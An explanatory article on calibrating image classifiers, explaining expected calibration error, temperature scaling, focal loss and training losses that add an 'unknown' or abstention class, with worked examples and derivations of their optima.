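# Training image classifiers to be calibrated by adding an unknown class to the loss

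## What is a calibrated classifier, and what is an unknown class?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as cat, ship and truck. Today it is nearly always a neural network. With each answer it gives a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that is supposed to be the probability that the answer is right. A hospital can use that number to decide which scans a doctor should look at again, and a car's software can use it to decide when to rely on another sensor. These uses require a *calibrated* classifier, one whose confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the pictures it labels with 80% confidence belong to the class it named.

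Many networks are not calibrated, and researchers have looked for remedies both during and after training. One approach during training adds an "unknown" class to the network's outputs and changes the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, so that probability moves to the unknown class when an image is hard to classify or belongs to none of the real classes.

### Where confidence comes from

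Call the number of real classes K. For each image, the last layer of the network computes K raw scores, one per class. These scores are the *logits*, and they can be any real numbers. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

If a network gives three classes logits of 4, 2 and 1, their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability, here 0.84, is its confidence.

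Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the *cross-entropy*. For a single image, this is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the true class. In the example, the loss is 0.17 if the first class is true and 2.17 if the second is.

In theory, this loss should produce calibrated probabilities because it is a "proper scoring rule", meaning that no prediction scores better on average than the true class probabilities. But Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that this guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite data. Real training sets are finite, each image usually has one label with no indication of uncertainty, and a large network can fit every label.

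Once it has done so, the loss is still above zero, and an easy way to lower it further is to make all the logits bigger. Doubling the logits in the example to 8, 4 and 2 raises the probability of the first class from 0.84 to 0.98. If that class is the true one, the loss drops from 0.17 to 0.02, although the predicted class doesn't change. But if a new image has the same logits and its true class is the second, doubling them raises the loss from 2.17 to 4.02, and the network is 98% confident in a wrong answer.

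This is roughly what happens in practice. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 (a widely used convolutional network) for 350 passes over CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. After pass 150, the average loss on test images rose sharply. The rise came entirely from images the network got wrong, while the loss on images it got right kept falling. Cross-entropy reaches its minimum on the training set only as the weights grow without bound, so the loss itself does not stop the inflation.

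Stopping training earlier to keep the probabilities from getting worse also makes the classifier less accurate. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10. Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test loss rose because its probabilities were getting worse.

### Measuring the mismatch

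A classifier is perfectly calibrated if P(prediction is right | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1. Nobody can check this exactly on a finite test set, because few images get the same confidence. The usual workaround is to group predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1, and compare the average confidence in each bin with its accuracy.

A *reliability diagram* plots this comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The model is overconfident in bins below the diagonal, where it is right less often than its confidence implies, and underconfident in bins above it.

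The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number. It averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by the share of predictions in it:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

For example, a model tested on 100 images might make 60 predictions at confidence 0.9, of which 80% are right, and 40 at confidence 0.6, of which 65% are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8%. Average confidence over the whole set is 78% and overall accuracy is 74%, a difference of only four points, because the underconfident bin partly offsets the overconfident one. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so the two don't cancel. Guo and colleagues found that most of their networks had an ECE between 4% and 10%, while the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 reached 16.5%.

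Two variants of ECE are common. *Adaptive ECE* sets the bin edges so that every bin holds the same number of predictions, which stops the crowded top bin from dominating the result. *Classwise ECE* measures the calibration of the probabilities for all K classes, whereas ordinary ECE uses only the probability of the predicted class.

All of these depend on choices that differ between papers. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of examples. The estimates can also be strongly biased. An ECE of 2.1% in one paper and 1.8% in another may therefore be weak evidence of which model is better calibrated.

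### What a low ECE leaves out

A model can have a perfect ECE and still be useless. With ten equally common classes, a network that assigns 10% to each class for every image has an ECE of zero, because it is 10% confident and right 10% of the time.

A less obvious failing is that a classifier's confidence can rank its predictions poorly. This matters because people often need to know which answers to trust. *Selective classification* formalizes this decision by having the model answer only when a score, usually its confidence, passes a threshold, and abstain otherwise. The share of inputs it answers is the *coverage*. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, raises accuracy on the inputs it still answers.

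With a confidence threshold of 0.7, the model answers 60 of the 100 images and gets 80% of them right. It makes 74 correct predictions in total, so if its confidence scores ranked every correct prediction above every wrong one, all 60 answers would be right. Changing the confidence scores from 0.9 to 0.8 and from 0.6 to 0.65 reduces ECE from 8% to zero, but the same 60 images still rank highest and the model still gets 80% of them right.

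Rabanser and Papernot (2025) explain in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that any correction that keeps predictions in the same order of confidence does not change accuracy at any coverage. Improving that accuracy requires reordering the predictions, which takes information beyond the confidence score. Training with a new loss can in principle reorder them because it changes the network itself, but a fall in ECE is not evidence that it has. Papers on the unknown class report ECE, accuracy at a given coverage, or both, and the two measures are easy to confuse.

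### Two standard remedies

The simplest correction after training is *temperature scaling*, which divides all the logits by a single positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax. With T = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence drops from 0.84 to 0.63. A temperature below 1 sharpens the probabilities. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. Fitting T means finding the value that minimises cross-entropy on labelled images held out from training, which takes a fraction of a second.

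Temperature scaling is crude but works well. On the 110-layer ResNet that Guo and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, it cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. It can slightly change how images rank by confidence, because changing the temperature affects an image with one strong rival class differently from an image with many weak ones. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests of three networks on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling consistently lowered ECE but left the gap between the networks' rankings and a perfect ranking largely unchanged.

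*Focal loss* acts during training. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, designed it for a different problem. A detector that scans a photograph for objects meets huge numbers of easy background patches, and their combined loss swamps that of the few hard cases. The remedy was to multiply cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the network gets better at an example:

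focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ · log p

Here p is again the probability of the true class, and γ is a number the user picks. With γ = 0 the formula is plain cross-entropy.

Mukhoti and colleagues saw that the same factor could limit confidence. They compared the size of one image's gradient with respect to the weights under focal loss and cross-entropy, and found a ratio of (1 − p)^γ − γ·p·(1 − p)^(γ−1)·log p. For γ = 2, the ratio is about 0.03 when p is 0.9 and about 1.2 when p is 0.1. An image that the network already classifies with 90% probability therefore does little to enlarge the logits further, while a badly misclassified image affects the weights slightly more than it would under cross-entropy. Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023), in *Calibration of Neural Networks*, measured ResNet-50 models that Mukhoti's group had trained on CIFAR-100 and found an ECE of 18.1% with cross-entropy and 5.0% with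 focal loss at γ = 3.

Focal loss is not a proper scoring rule, so when an image's true class is a matter of chance, the outputs that minimise the loss may differ from the true probabilities.

Both remedies became popular when the main problem was overconfidence, but some newer models are underconfident. In 2021 Minderer and colleagues found that newer designs, such as the Vision Transformer, were much better calibrated than the networks of 2017. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested a later generation (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) on ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes, and found these models systematically underconfident on ordinary test images. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.6%. *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (Ni, Zhao and colleagues, 2025)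 reports that mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, also tends to produce underconfident networks, and that most calibration methods overlook underconfidence.

Temperature scaling can correct both overconfidence and underconfidence, since T can be above or below 1. A loss that only lowers confidence would make calibration worse for an underconfident model like ConvNeXt. This is a concern for an unknown class, because any probability it receives must come from the real classes.

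### One more output

*Energy-Based Open-World Uncertainty Modeling for Confidence Calibration* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) traced overconfidence to the softmax, whose K probabilities always add up to one. A network trained on cats, dogs and horses must therefore divide 100% of its probability among those three classes, even when it is shown a teapot. It could give each class a third, but training on labelled animals never requires that answer. With only two classes, the confidence cannot drop below one half for any image.

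An extra output for the unknown class takes some of the probability that would otherwise go to the real classes. If we add a fourth logit to the earlier example, equal to the leading logit of 4, the probabilities become 0.46, 0.06 and 0.02 for the real classes and 0.46 for the unknown class. Confidence in the leading class falls from 0.84 to 0.46, even though the three original logits haven't changed.

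Every label in an ordinary training set names one of the K real classes. Any probability assigned to the unknown class is therefore taken from the true class, and training with cross-entropy alone pushes it towards zero. To prevent this, a method needs another training signal that rewards putting probability on the unknown class. Methods differ most in this signal, which largely determines what a high "unknown" probability means.

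One family of methods leaves the training set unchanged and uses the unknown class for labelled images that the network finds hard. The network can reduce its loss on a hard image by moving probability into the extra output. *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention* (Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019) used this to set aside training images with unreliable labels. In its loss, a large cross-entropy error on an image pushes probability into an "abstention" class, and a separate penalty keeps the network from abstaining on everything. *Deep Gamblers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) treated classification as a horse race in which a gambler bets on the classes, and the extra output is the money the gambler keeps back. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2021) steers an image towards abstention when the model's own predictions give little support to its label. These methods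 grew out of work on noisy labels and selective classification, and *Socrates Loss* (Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to calibration. In all of them, a high unknown output marks an image that probably does belong to a real class but is hard to place, such as a blurred photo of a cat.

**Artificial samples.** Another option is to generate examples for the extra class. Wang and colleagues do this during training, using a random search to draw points in the network's internal feature space, which takes much less computation than generating whole images. The network learns to give these points a high unknown probability. Earlier work used generative models to produce images just outside the boundaries of the known classes. The unknown probability is then meant to rise as an input moves away from the training data, whether or not the input is hard to classify among the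 known classes.

**Real outlier images.** An outlier is an input that belongs to none of the K classes, such as the teapot among the animals. In *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021) took 100,000 unlabelled pictures from a separate collection, labelled them all K+1 and trained with ordinary cross-entropy. The extra class has its own training images, so no special loss is necessary, though it is disputed how well this approach generalises to unfamiliar kinds of outlier. Detecting outliers is also a different aim from calibration as defined above. ECE on a standard test set covers only images that belong to one of the K classes, so a network could become very good at detecting teapots while its ECE on cats, dogs and horses stayed the same.

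## How can a model learn to answer "unknown" when no training image has that label?

Cross-entropy alone pushes u, the probability of the unknown class, towards zero, so a loss that trains a network to abstain must push u up on some images. The training labels cover only the K real classes, so the loss has to select those images by how badly the network predicts their labels.

Thulasidasan and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and *Self-Adaptive Training* introduced three different rules for learning to answer "unknown" without images labelled that way in 2019 and 2020. The rules are easier to compare using p, the probability the network gives the true class, and r = p / (1 − u), where u is the probability it gives "unknown". Dividing by 1 − u renormalises p over the real classes, so r is the probability the network would give the true class if it could not abstain. For example, if p = 0.3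 and u = 0.4, then r = 0.5.

### A price for abstaining

Thulasidasan and colleagues wanted to train on data with unreliable labels. Their "deep abstaining classifier" uses this loss:

loss = (1 − u) · (−log r) + α · log(1 / (1 − u))

The left-hand term is cross-entropy on the renormalised probabilities, multiplied by 1 − u, so a wrong answer adds less to the loss when the network abstains. The right-hand term penalises abstaining. It is zero when u is zero and grows without limit as u approaches 1, and α sets how steep it is. With a very large α the network never abstains, and with α at zero it can abstain on every image without penalty.

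Between these extremes, the gradient with respect to the unknown logit is u · [α − (1 − u) · (−log r)]. Gradient descent moves a logit against its gradient, so the unknown output grows on an image when

α < (1 − u) · (−log r)

Suppose α is 1 and the network gives an image's true class an r of 0.11. Then −log r is about 2.2, and with u at 0.1 the right-hand side is about 2, so u rises. As it rises, the factor 1 − u shrinks, and u stops rising at about 0.55. For an image with r = 0.84, −log r is only 0.17, so u falls to zero. In general, if r stayed fixed, u would settle at 1 − α / (−log r), or at zero if −log r is below α. This formula is not in the paper, but it follows from setting the gradient to zero.

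In practice, r changes during training. Thulasidasan and colleagues proved that the gradient never pushes the true-class logit down, even when the network is abstaining, so the network can keep learning an image's label while abstaining on it. This helps with difficult but correctly labelled images. The network abstains on them at first, but r gradually rises until abstaining would increase the loss overall.

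Wrong labels are a problem because a large network can learn them too. The paper shows that if α is constant and training goes on long enough, the share of images on which the network abstains tends to either zero or one. It tends to one when α is close to zero, because u quickly saturates near 1, the gradients vanish and learning stops. Otherwise the network eventually fits every label, including the wrong ones, and abstains on nothing.

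To avoid total abstention, the method adjusts α during training. For the first 20 epochs (passes over the training set), the network learns without abstaining while the program keeps a running average of (1 − u) · (−log r), the level α must stay below for abstention to grow. The program then sets α to 1/64 of that average and raises it by a fixed amount each epoch, up to a final value chosen by the user.

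If the average is 0.64, for example, α starts at 0.01. By the formula above, an image with r = 0.9 would end up with u at about 0.9, and only images with r at roughly 0.99 or more would avoid abstention. So the network starts by abstaining on almost every image, then classifies more of them as it learns them and α rises.

#### Smudges, monkeys and blur

Thulasidasan and colleagues tested this on STL-10, a set of small colour photographs with ten classes and only 5,000 labelled training images. They added a smudge to 10% of the training images and gave those images random labels. An ordinary network scored over 82% when trained on the clean data, but below 75% when trained on the altered data.

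As expected, the abstaining classifier abstained on all but the easiest images when the warm-up ended, then on fewer and fewer. Between epochs 120 and 150 it levelled off at about 10% of the training set, and these were the smudged images. At the epoch with the best validation score, it also abstained on most of the smudged test images and few others. Maps of pixel importance showed that the smudge outweighed everything else in the picture. When the researchers showed the network the same image without the smudge, it named the right class.

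This experiment shows how a network can answer "unknown" on a test image, when it has no label to compute a loss from. During training, smudged images consistently had unpredictable labels, so the network learned to associate the smudge with the extra output, much as it would learn to associate wings with birds. A network trained this way can only flag difficulty that is visible in the image and resembles difficulty in the training set.

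The visible sign can be more complex than a smudge. In another test, every training image of a monkey got a random label, and the classifier learned to abstain on about 80% of the monkeys in the test set. An ordinary network trained on the same data got about 20% of the monkeys right. It also made many wrong predictions on them with confidence above 0.9, so a confidence threshold would have let those mistakes through. When the researchers blurred 20% of the images and randomised their labels, the classifier again learned to abstain on most of the blurred ones. Its accuracy on the images it answered was about 79%, against 63% for an ordinary network, which had to answer the blurred images too.

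The abstaining classifier was at most slightly better at selective classification than an ordinary network with a confidence threshold. In the smudge experiment, the two had nearly the same accuracy at each level of coverage. In the monkey experiment, the abstaining classifier had a small but consistent lead. The large improvement with smudges came after the researchers deleted the images that the classifier had rejected and trained a new network on the rest.

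The same kind of cleaning also worked when the wrong labels had no visible cause. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels randomised, a ResNet-34 reached 85.4% accuracy. Here the abstaining classifier served only to find suspect images, those whose labels still disagreed with its renormalised predictions at the best validation epoch. Removing them cut the training set by 41% and left 3% of the remaining labels wrong. A new network trained on the remaining images reached 90.7%, almost the same as the 91.0% from removing exactly the wrongly labelled images. At 80% noise the gap was much larger, 74.8% against 86.4%.

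The network did not keep abstaining as training continued, though. In the smudge experiment, cutting the learning rate at epoch 160 caused it to start memorising the random labels. In runs with a constant α, abstention dropped sharply when the learning rate fell at epochs 60 and 120, and accuracy on validation images suffered. Thulasidasan and colleagues suggest that smaller steps let the network settle into narrow minima where it can fit random labels. Adjusting α keeps the network from abstaining on everything but doesn't prevent this memorisation, so someone has to monitor a validation set and stop training in time.

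### A bet with money held back

Liu and colleagues designed their loss for selective classification and based it on the theory of gambling. A gambler with one unit of money bets part of it on each of K horses and keeps an amount u in reserve. The winning horse pays o for every unit bet on it, and the other bets are lost. If the gambler bet p on the winner, they leave with o · p + u. The average logarithm of this amount is called the *doubling rate*, and maximising it makes the gambler's money grow fastest over many races.

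For a classifier, the horses are the classes, the winner is the true class, and the reserve is the unknown output. Dividing the gambler's final sum by the constant o and flipping the sign of the logarithm gives the *gambler's loss*:

loss = −log(p + u / o)

The payoff o has to be between 1 and K. Otherwise, the best decision about whether to abstain is the same for every image. If o is 1 or less, a winning bet returns no more than the stake, so the gambler should never bet and the network should always abstain. If o is more than K, the gambler can bet 1/K of the money on each horse and be certain of getting back o/K times the original amount, which is a profit. The gambler should then hold nothing back, so the best u is zero.

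Suppose a network with ten classes and a payoff of 6 gives 0.5 to cat and 0.5 to the unknown class. The loss adds 0.5/6, or 0.083, to the probability of the correct class. If the image is a cat, the loss is −log(0.5 + 0.083), or 0.54. If it is a dog, the loss is −log(0.083), or 2.48. Ordinary cross-entropy would be infinite for the dog because the network gave that class a probability of zero, but the probability on the unknown class limits the loss.

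Differentiating the loss shows that training raises the unknown output u on an image when r < 1/o, where r is the probability the true class would get if the network had to choose a real class. With a payoff o of 6, u grows on images where r is less than one sixth. While u is small, the abstaining classifier with α = log o has the same condition.

In the abstaining classifier, the upward push on u weakens as u rises and eventually stops. But in the gambler's loss, the condition for u to rise doesn't depend on u, so if r stays below 1/o for an image, u can keep rising to 1. Intermediate values can still arise because images that look alike get similar outputs, and some of them push u up while others push it down.

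#### Selective error

To act as a selective classifier, the trained network ranks the test images by u and answers only those with the lowest values. The table compares its percentage of wrong answers on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house-number digits) with that of an ordinary network that ranks images by its confidence. The figures are averages over three runs, as collected in the journal version of *Self-Adaptive Training*.

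| Coverage | CIFAR-10, confidence | CIFAR-10, gambler's loss | SVHN, confidence | SVHN, gambler's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79 | 6.12 | 3.21 | 3.24 |
| 95% | 4.55 | 3.49 | 1.39 | 1.36 |
| 90% | 2.89 | 2.19 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 85% | 1.78 | 1.09 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 80% | 1.05 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

On CIFAR-10, part of the advantage is that the network trained with the gambler's loss is a better classifier, making 10% fewer errors even when it answers every image. The gap grows to 37% fewer errors at 80% coverage, or about 53 errors instead of 84 on the 8,000 test images it answers. The advantage disappears at 70% coverage, where the error is 0.43% with the gambler's loss and 0.42% with plain confidence.

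SVHN is the cleaner comparison because the two networks are equally accurate at full coverage. The lower error at 80% to 90% coverage must therefore come from a better ranking of the images, though the gain is modest, at about 0.1 percentage points. The networks also differ in both the training loss and the score used for ranking, so the comparison doesn't show whether the unknown output itself caused the gain.

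#### Why the network can end up abstaining on everything

On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues found that a network trained with a payoff below 6.3 ended up abstaining on every image, unless it had first trained with cross-entropy. The condition r < 1/o explains why. A new network gives roughly the same probability to all eleven outputs, so r is about 1/10 for every image. If the payoff o is below 10, 1/o is larger than r, so at the start of training every image raises the unknown output.

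The pushes on the real classes nearly cancel out, because an image of a cat raises the cat logit and lowers the dog logit, and an image of a dog does the reverse. The network has to find features that separate cats from dogs, which takes time. Raising u on all images only requires a larger constant in one logit. With a payoff of 6, this cuts the average loss from 2.24 to log 6, or 1.79, before the network has learned anything about the pictures. With a payoff of 9, it lowers the loss by only 0.10, and the initial push on the unknown logit is less than a fifth as strong.

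Once the network abstains on everything, it is hard to train it out of doing so. The gradient that raises the true-class logit is proportional to p, which is close to zero when u is close to 1, so the network gets almost no signal to classify. A network that classified every training image correctly and with certainty would have a loss of zero, far lower than the loss from abstaining on everything, but training fails to reach that solution.

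Warming up with cross-entropy raises r above 1/o for most images, so these images push u down when the gambler's loss takes over. Only images that the network still gets badly wrong push u up. Thulasidasan and colleagues also warm up their abstaining classifier, but they do it to save time. They report that the only effect of skipping the warm-up is longer training.

The risk of collapse depends on the data as well as the payoff. *Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (2020), a follow-up study of the gambler's loss, tested the loss on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with half of the labels corrupted. Learning worked at a payoff of 8.21 and almost completely failed at 8.20. By the paper's formula, a network that had learned the clean pattern at 8.20 would have a loss of about 1.68, compared with 2.10 for always abstaining, so here too the network was stuck in a worse solution.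 Lowering the payoff had improved accuracy by more than ten percentage points before the collapse, so tuning is difficult because the best value can lie close to the point where training fails.

The same paper proposed giving each image its own payoff, calculated from the network's current outputs:

o = (Σ_k p_k)² / Σ_k p_k²

The sums run over the K real classes. The result can be read as the number of classes the network is still undecided between. It is K when the probabilities are equal and 1 when one class has all the probability. If the network starts with equal probabilities, the payoff is therefore K, and the loss does not push the network towards abstaining at first. The payoff falls only as the network begins to prefer some classes over others.

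On MNIST with 80% of labels corrupted, test accuracy was 21.7% with cross-entropy, 46.7% with a fixed payoff and 95.0% with an adjustable one. This is strong evidence that the timing of abstention matters, at least with extreme label noise. The CIFAR-10 runs still started with ten epochs of cross-entropy.

### A target that follows the predictions

*Self-Adaptive Training* started from the observation that a network's predictions can be more accurate than the noisy labels it is trained on. The paper gave random labels to 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images, which left about 60% of the labels correct. Partway through training, the network's predictions matched the true labels on more than 80% of the training images. Later it memorised the wrong labels and lost this advantage.

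The method therefore gradually mixes the network's own predictions into its training targets. The original version has no unknown class, so each image's targets cover only the real classes. On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, the final targets were correct for 94.6% of the training images, and a ResNet-34 reached 92.6% test accuracy, two points higher than with the abstaining classifier's cleaning procedure. Without the running average, accuracy fell to 72.0%.

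The version for selective classification adds an unknown class and needs only one number per image, the *adaptive target* t for the true class. It starts at 1, as the label demands, and moves slightly towards the network's prediction every epoch:

t ← 0.99 · t + 0.01 · p

The loss splits the image's target between its label and the unknown class:

loss = −[t · log p + (1 − t) · log u]

When t = 1, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. If t has fallen to 0.6, the loss is lowest when p is 0.6 and u is 0.4. In general, the gradient moves p towards t and u towards 1 − t, so the unknown output for an image increases when u < 1 − t.

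The difference 1 − t measures how far the network's past predictions fell short of the label. Suppose the network keeps giving an image labelled "cat" a probability of 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog. The target for cat drifts down towards 0.6, the target for unknown rises towards 0.4, and the target for dog stays at zero. The loss therefore trains the network to express doubt between two real classes as probability of "unknown", which affects the class probabilities.

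The slow start also works as a warm-up. Since t can lose at most 1% of its value per epoch, it is at least 0.90 after ten epochs, and the loss is still close to cross-entropy. By the end of the 300 epochs used in the experiments, the original label contributes only about 5% of the target, and the rest comes from the network's own predictions during training.

#### Why the outcome depends on the path

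The target and the prediction follow each other, so the loss does not determine where they should meet. If p = t and u = 1 − t, the gradient is zero and the target stops moving. This is true for every value of t between 0 and 1, so each one is a fixed point, which further training on that image leaves unchanged.

A simplified example shows that the final u depends on how quickly the network learns, even when the image, its label and the loss stay the same. In this example, p starts at 0.09, as in a new network with eleven outputs, and t starts at 1. In every epoch, the target t moves toward p by 1% of the gap between them, and the network moves p toward t by a fixed share of the gap. If the network's share is 10%, p and t meet at 0.92, and the final u is 0.08. If it is 1%, they meet at 0.55, and u is 0.45. If it is 0.1%, they meet at 0.17, and u is 0.83.

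This dependence can be useful. Networks tend to learn clear images faster than confusing or mislabelled ones, so a high u picks out the images that took a long time to learn. But u also depends on the learning rate, the speed at which the target moves and the epoch at which it starts moving, so it has no fixed meaning as a probability.

The label-noise experiments give some idea of how much the schedule can matter. With 80% noise on CIFAR-10, letting the targets change from epoch 60 onward gave 78.6% accuracy, and starting at epoch 40 gave 68.3%. Starting at epoch 80 made almost no difference. The paper describes the method as insensitive to its settings, which is fair for moderate changes at 40% noise but hard to reconcile with the ten-point drop at 80%. These runs used the version without an unknown class, so they are only indirect evidence about u.

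The journal version includes a convergence proof for a simpler problem, linear regression. The proof shows that the difference between prediction and target shrinks to zero if the learning rate is small enough, but it doesn't establish what value they reach. According to the paper, the starting targets help to prevent collapse because they differ between classes and force the network to tell the classes apart. Abstaining on everything (t = 0 and u = 1) is also a fixed point, but training starts from t = 1 and u = 0.

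In selective classification, the results on CIFAR-10 were close to those of the gambler's loss. The error at 90% coverage was 1.93%, compared with 2.19% for the gambler's loss, and at 80% coverage it was 0.67%, compared with 0.66%. The difference was clearer on SVHN, where the error at 90% coverage was 0.60%, compared with 0.76%, although this network also made fewer errors at full coverage (2.75% compared with 3.24%). The largest gain was on Dogs vs. Cats, which has only two classes. The error there at 80% coverage was 0.15%, compared with 0.46% for the gambler's loss and 0.68% for plain confidence. The figures for the older methods came from earlier papers, so the methods were not run side by side.

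*Self-Adaptive Training* says in its abstract that the method "dynamically calibrates" training, but there the phrase means correcting the targets. None of the three losses was designed to make confidence match accuracy, and the main experiments measured accuracy on noisy data or error at a given coverage. Error at a given coverage depends only on how u ranks the images, so it doesn't measure calibration.

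Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the potential of the gambler's loss and self-adaptive training for calibration was still "underexplored". When they analysed self-adaptive training, they found a correlation between the average probability in the unknown class and how well calibrated the network was. This finding became the starting point for Socrates Loss.

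## Are the class probabilities still correct when an unknown class shares the softmax?

To measure the calibration of a network with an unknown class, we must first choose which number to treat as its confidence. In the earlier example, adding an unknown logit of 4 lowered the leading class's probability from 0.84 to 0.46. Renormalising over the K real classes brings back 0.84, because it cancels the unknown logit's effect and leaves an ordinary softmax.

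The two numbers can't both be calibrated, and the loss determines which of them is right, if either is. Suppose 60% of the images that look like a certain blurred photo show cats, 30% show dogs and 10% show foxes. A calibrated network should give "cat" a confidence of 0.6. The *population optimum* of a loss is the set of outputs that minimizes the average loss over all such images, assuming the network can produce any outputs. For plain cross-entropy, the optimum is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The optima below follow from the published formulas of the three losses but are not stated in the papers.

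### The abstaining classifier keeps the probabilities intact

Write q_k for the true probability of class k and r_k for its renormalised output. The average loss of the abstaining classifier of Thulasidasan and colleagues is then

(1 − u) · (−Σ_k q_k log r_k) + α · log(1 / (1 − u))

Only the sum depends on the r_k, and it is ordinary cross-entropy, so it is smallest when every r_k equals q_k. The renormalised outputs are therefore exactly right, whatever u is. At that point the sum equals the entropy of the true probabilities, H = −Σ_k q_k log q_k, which is zero when one class is certain and largest when all classes are equally likely. Minimising what remains over u gives

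u = max(0, 1 − α/H)

For the cat, dog and fox image, H is 0.90. With α = 0.5, the unknown output is 0.44 and the raw class outputs are 0.33, 0.17 and 0.06. Dividing the class outputs by their sum, 0.56, restores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With α = 1, the network doesn't abstain at all, because H is below α.

At the optimum, the unknown output u adds no information, because it can be computed from the entropy H of the renormalised outputs. It can also be a worse guide than the highest class probability to which answers to trust. At α = 0.5, an image with true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two classes has an unknown output of 0.26. An image with 0.65, 0.175 and 0.175 for three classes has a higher unknown output, 0.44, even though the best guess is right more often on that image. Ranking images by their highest class probability gives the highest accuracy at a given coverage, and ranking them by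 entropy sometimes gives a different order.

### The gambler's loss distorts them

The average gambler's loss is −Σ_k q_k log(p_k + u/o), where p_k is the raw output for class k and o is the payoff. No output can be negative, and they must all sum to one. Under those constraints, the minimum has a simple form. A class whose true probability is above u/o receives a bet of

p_k = q_k − u/o

and every other class gets nothing. If m classes receive a bet and their true probabilities add up to Q, then u = (1 − Q) / (1 − m/o) whenever some class is left without a bet. If every possible class receives one, u is zero.

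For the cat, dog and fox image with a payoff of 2.5, betting on cat and dog gives Q = 0.9 and m = 2, so u = 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 and u/o = 0.2. The outputs are 0.4 for cat, 0.1 for dog, 0 for fox and 0.5 for unknown. Fox gets no bet because its true probability, 0.1, is below u/o. The average loss is 0.83, compared with 0.90 for a network that reports the true probabilities and assigns 0 to unknown.

The raw confidence in cat is 0.4 and the renormalised confidence is 0.8, but the true probability is 0.6. On a test set of such images, both would have an ECE of 20%, with the raw confidence too low and the renormalised confidence too high. The errors always go in these directions when the network puts some probability on the unknown class and some on the leading class. Lowering the payoff makes the errors larger because the network then puts more probability on the unknown class.

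The probability of class k is p_k + u/o, the quantity inside the logarithm, provided that the class received a bet. This gives 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 for cat and 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 for dog. Fox received no bet, so the formula gives 0.2 instead of the correct 0.1. The formula is still enough for calibration in the ordinary sense, which concerns only the predicted class.

The class probabilities cannot be recovered from the outputs when the highest true probability is below 1/o, where o is the payoff. It is then best to bet nothing, so the unknown output u is 1 and every class output is zero. With a payoff of 2.5, this happens to any image whose most likely class has a probability below 0.4. An image split 39/31/30 between three classes gets the same outputs as one split evenly over ten, and no class output is highest for either image.

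The unknown output, u, can also be lower for a less certain prediction. Suppose an image is equally likely to be a cat or a dog and can't be anything else. With a payoff of 2.5, the gambler can put half the money on each and get back 1.25 times the stake for certain. Holding money back would only reduce the return, so u is zero. An image with class probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has a u of 0.17, so the cat-or-dog image ranks as the safer prediction. This matters in practice because the same thing happens at any payoff above 2, and the best CIFAR-10 model of Liu and colleagues used 2.2. Their networks still ranked test images fairly well by u, so either such even splits are rare or the trained networks were some way from the optimum.

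Liu and colleagues point out that the best rejection score can be computed from the class probabilities without separate training. They think the loss helps by making the network learn better internal features.

### An adaptive target distorts them more over time

*Self-Adaptive Training* has no fixed optimum, because its targets move during training. In an idealised case, the network can't tell the cat, dog and fox images apart and minimises its average loss in every epoch. If t_k is the current target for images labelled k, the best outputs are then p_k = q_k · t_k, with the rest going to the unknown class. All targets start at 1, so the outputs are correct at first. Each target then moves 1% of the way towards the corresponding output, and the targets of less likely classes shrink faster.

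After 300 epochs, the outputs are about 0.18 for cat, 0.04 for dog, 0.01 for fox and 0.78 for unknown. The renormalised confidence in cat has risen to 0.81. As with the gambler's loss, the raw confidence is too low and the renormalised confidence is too high. But here no fixed formula corrects them, because the size of the error depends on how long training has run. A real network can tell many of its training images apart, which would slow the drift.

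### Another meaning of "calibrated"

Some of the formal literature on classifiers that can abstain uses "calibrated" to mean something else. In the usual set-up, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, abstaining has a fixed loss c, and a right answer has a loss of 0. The best policy is to answer when the highest true class probability is above 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, and the network should abstain on the cat, dog and fox image.

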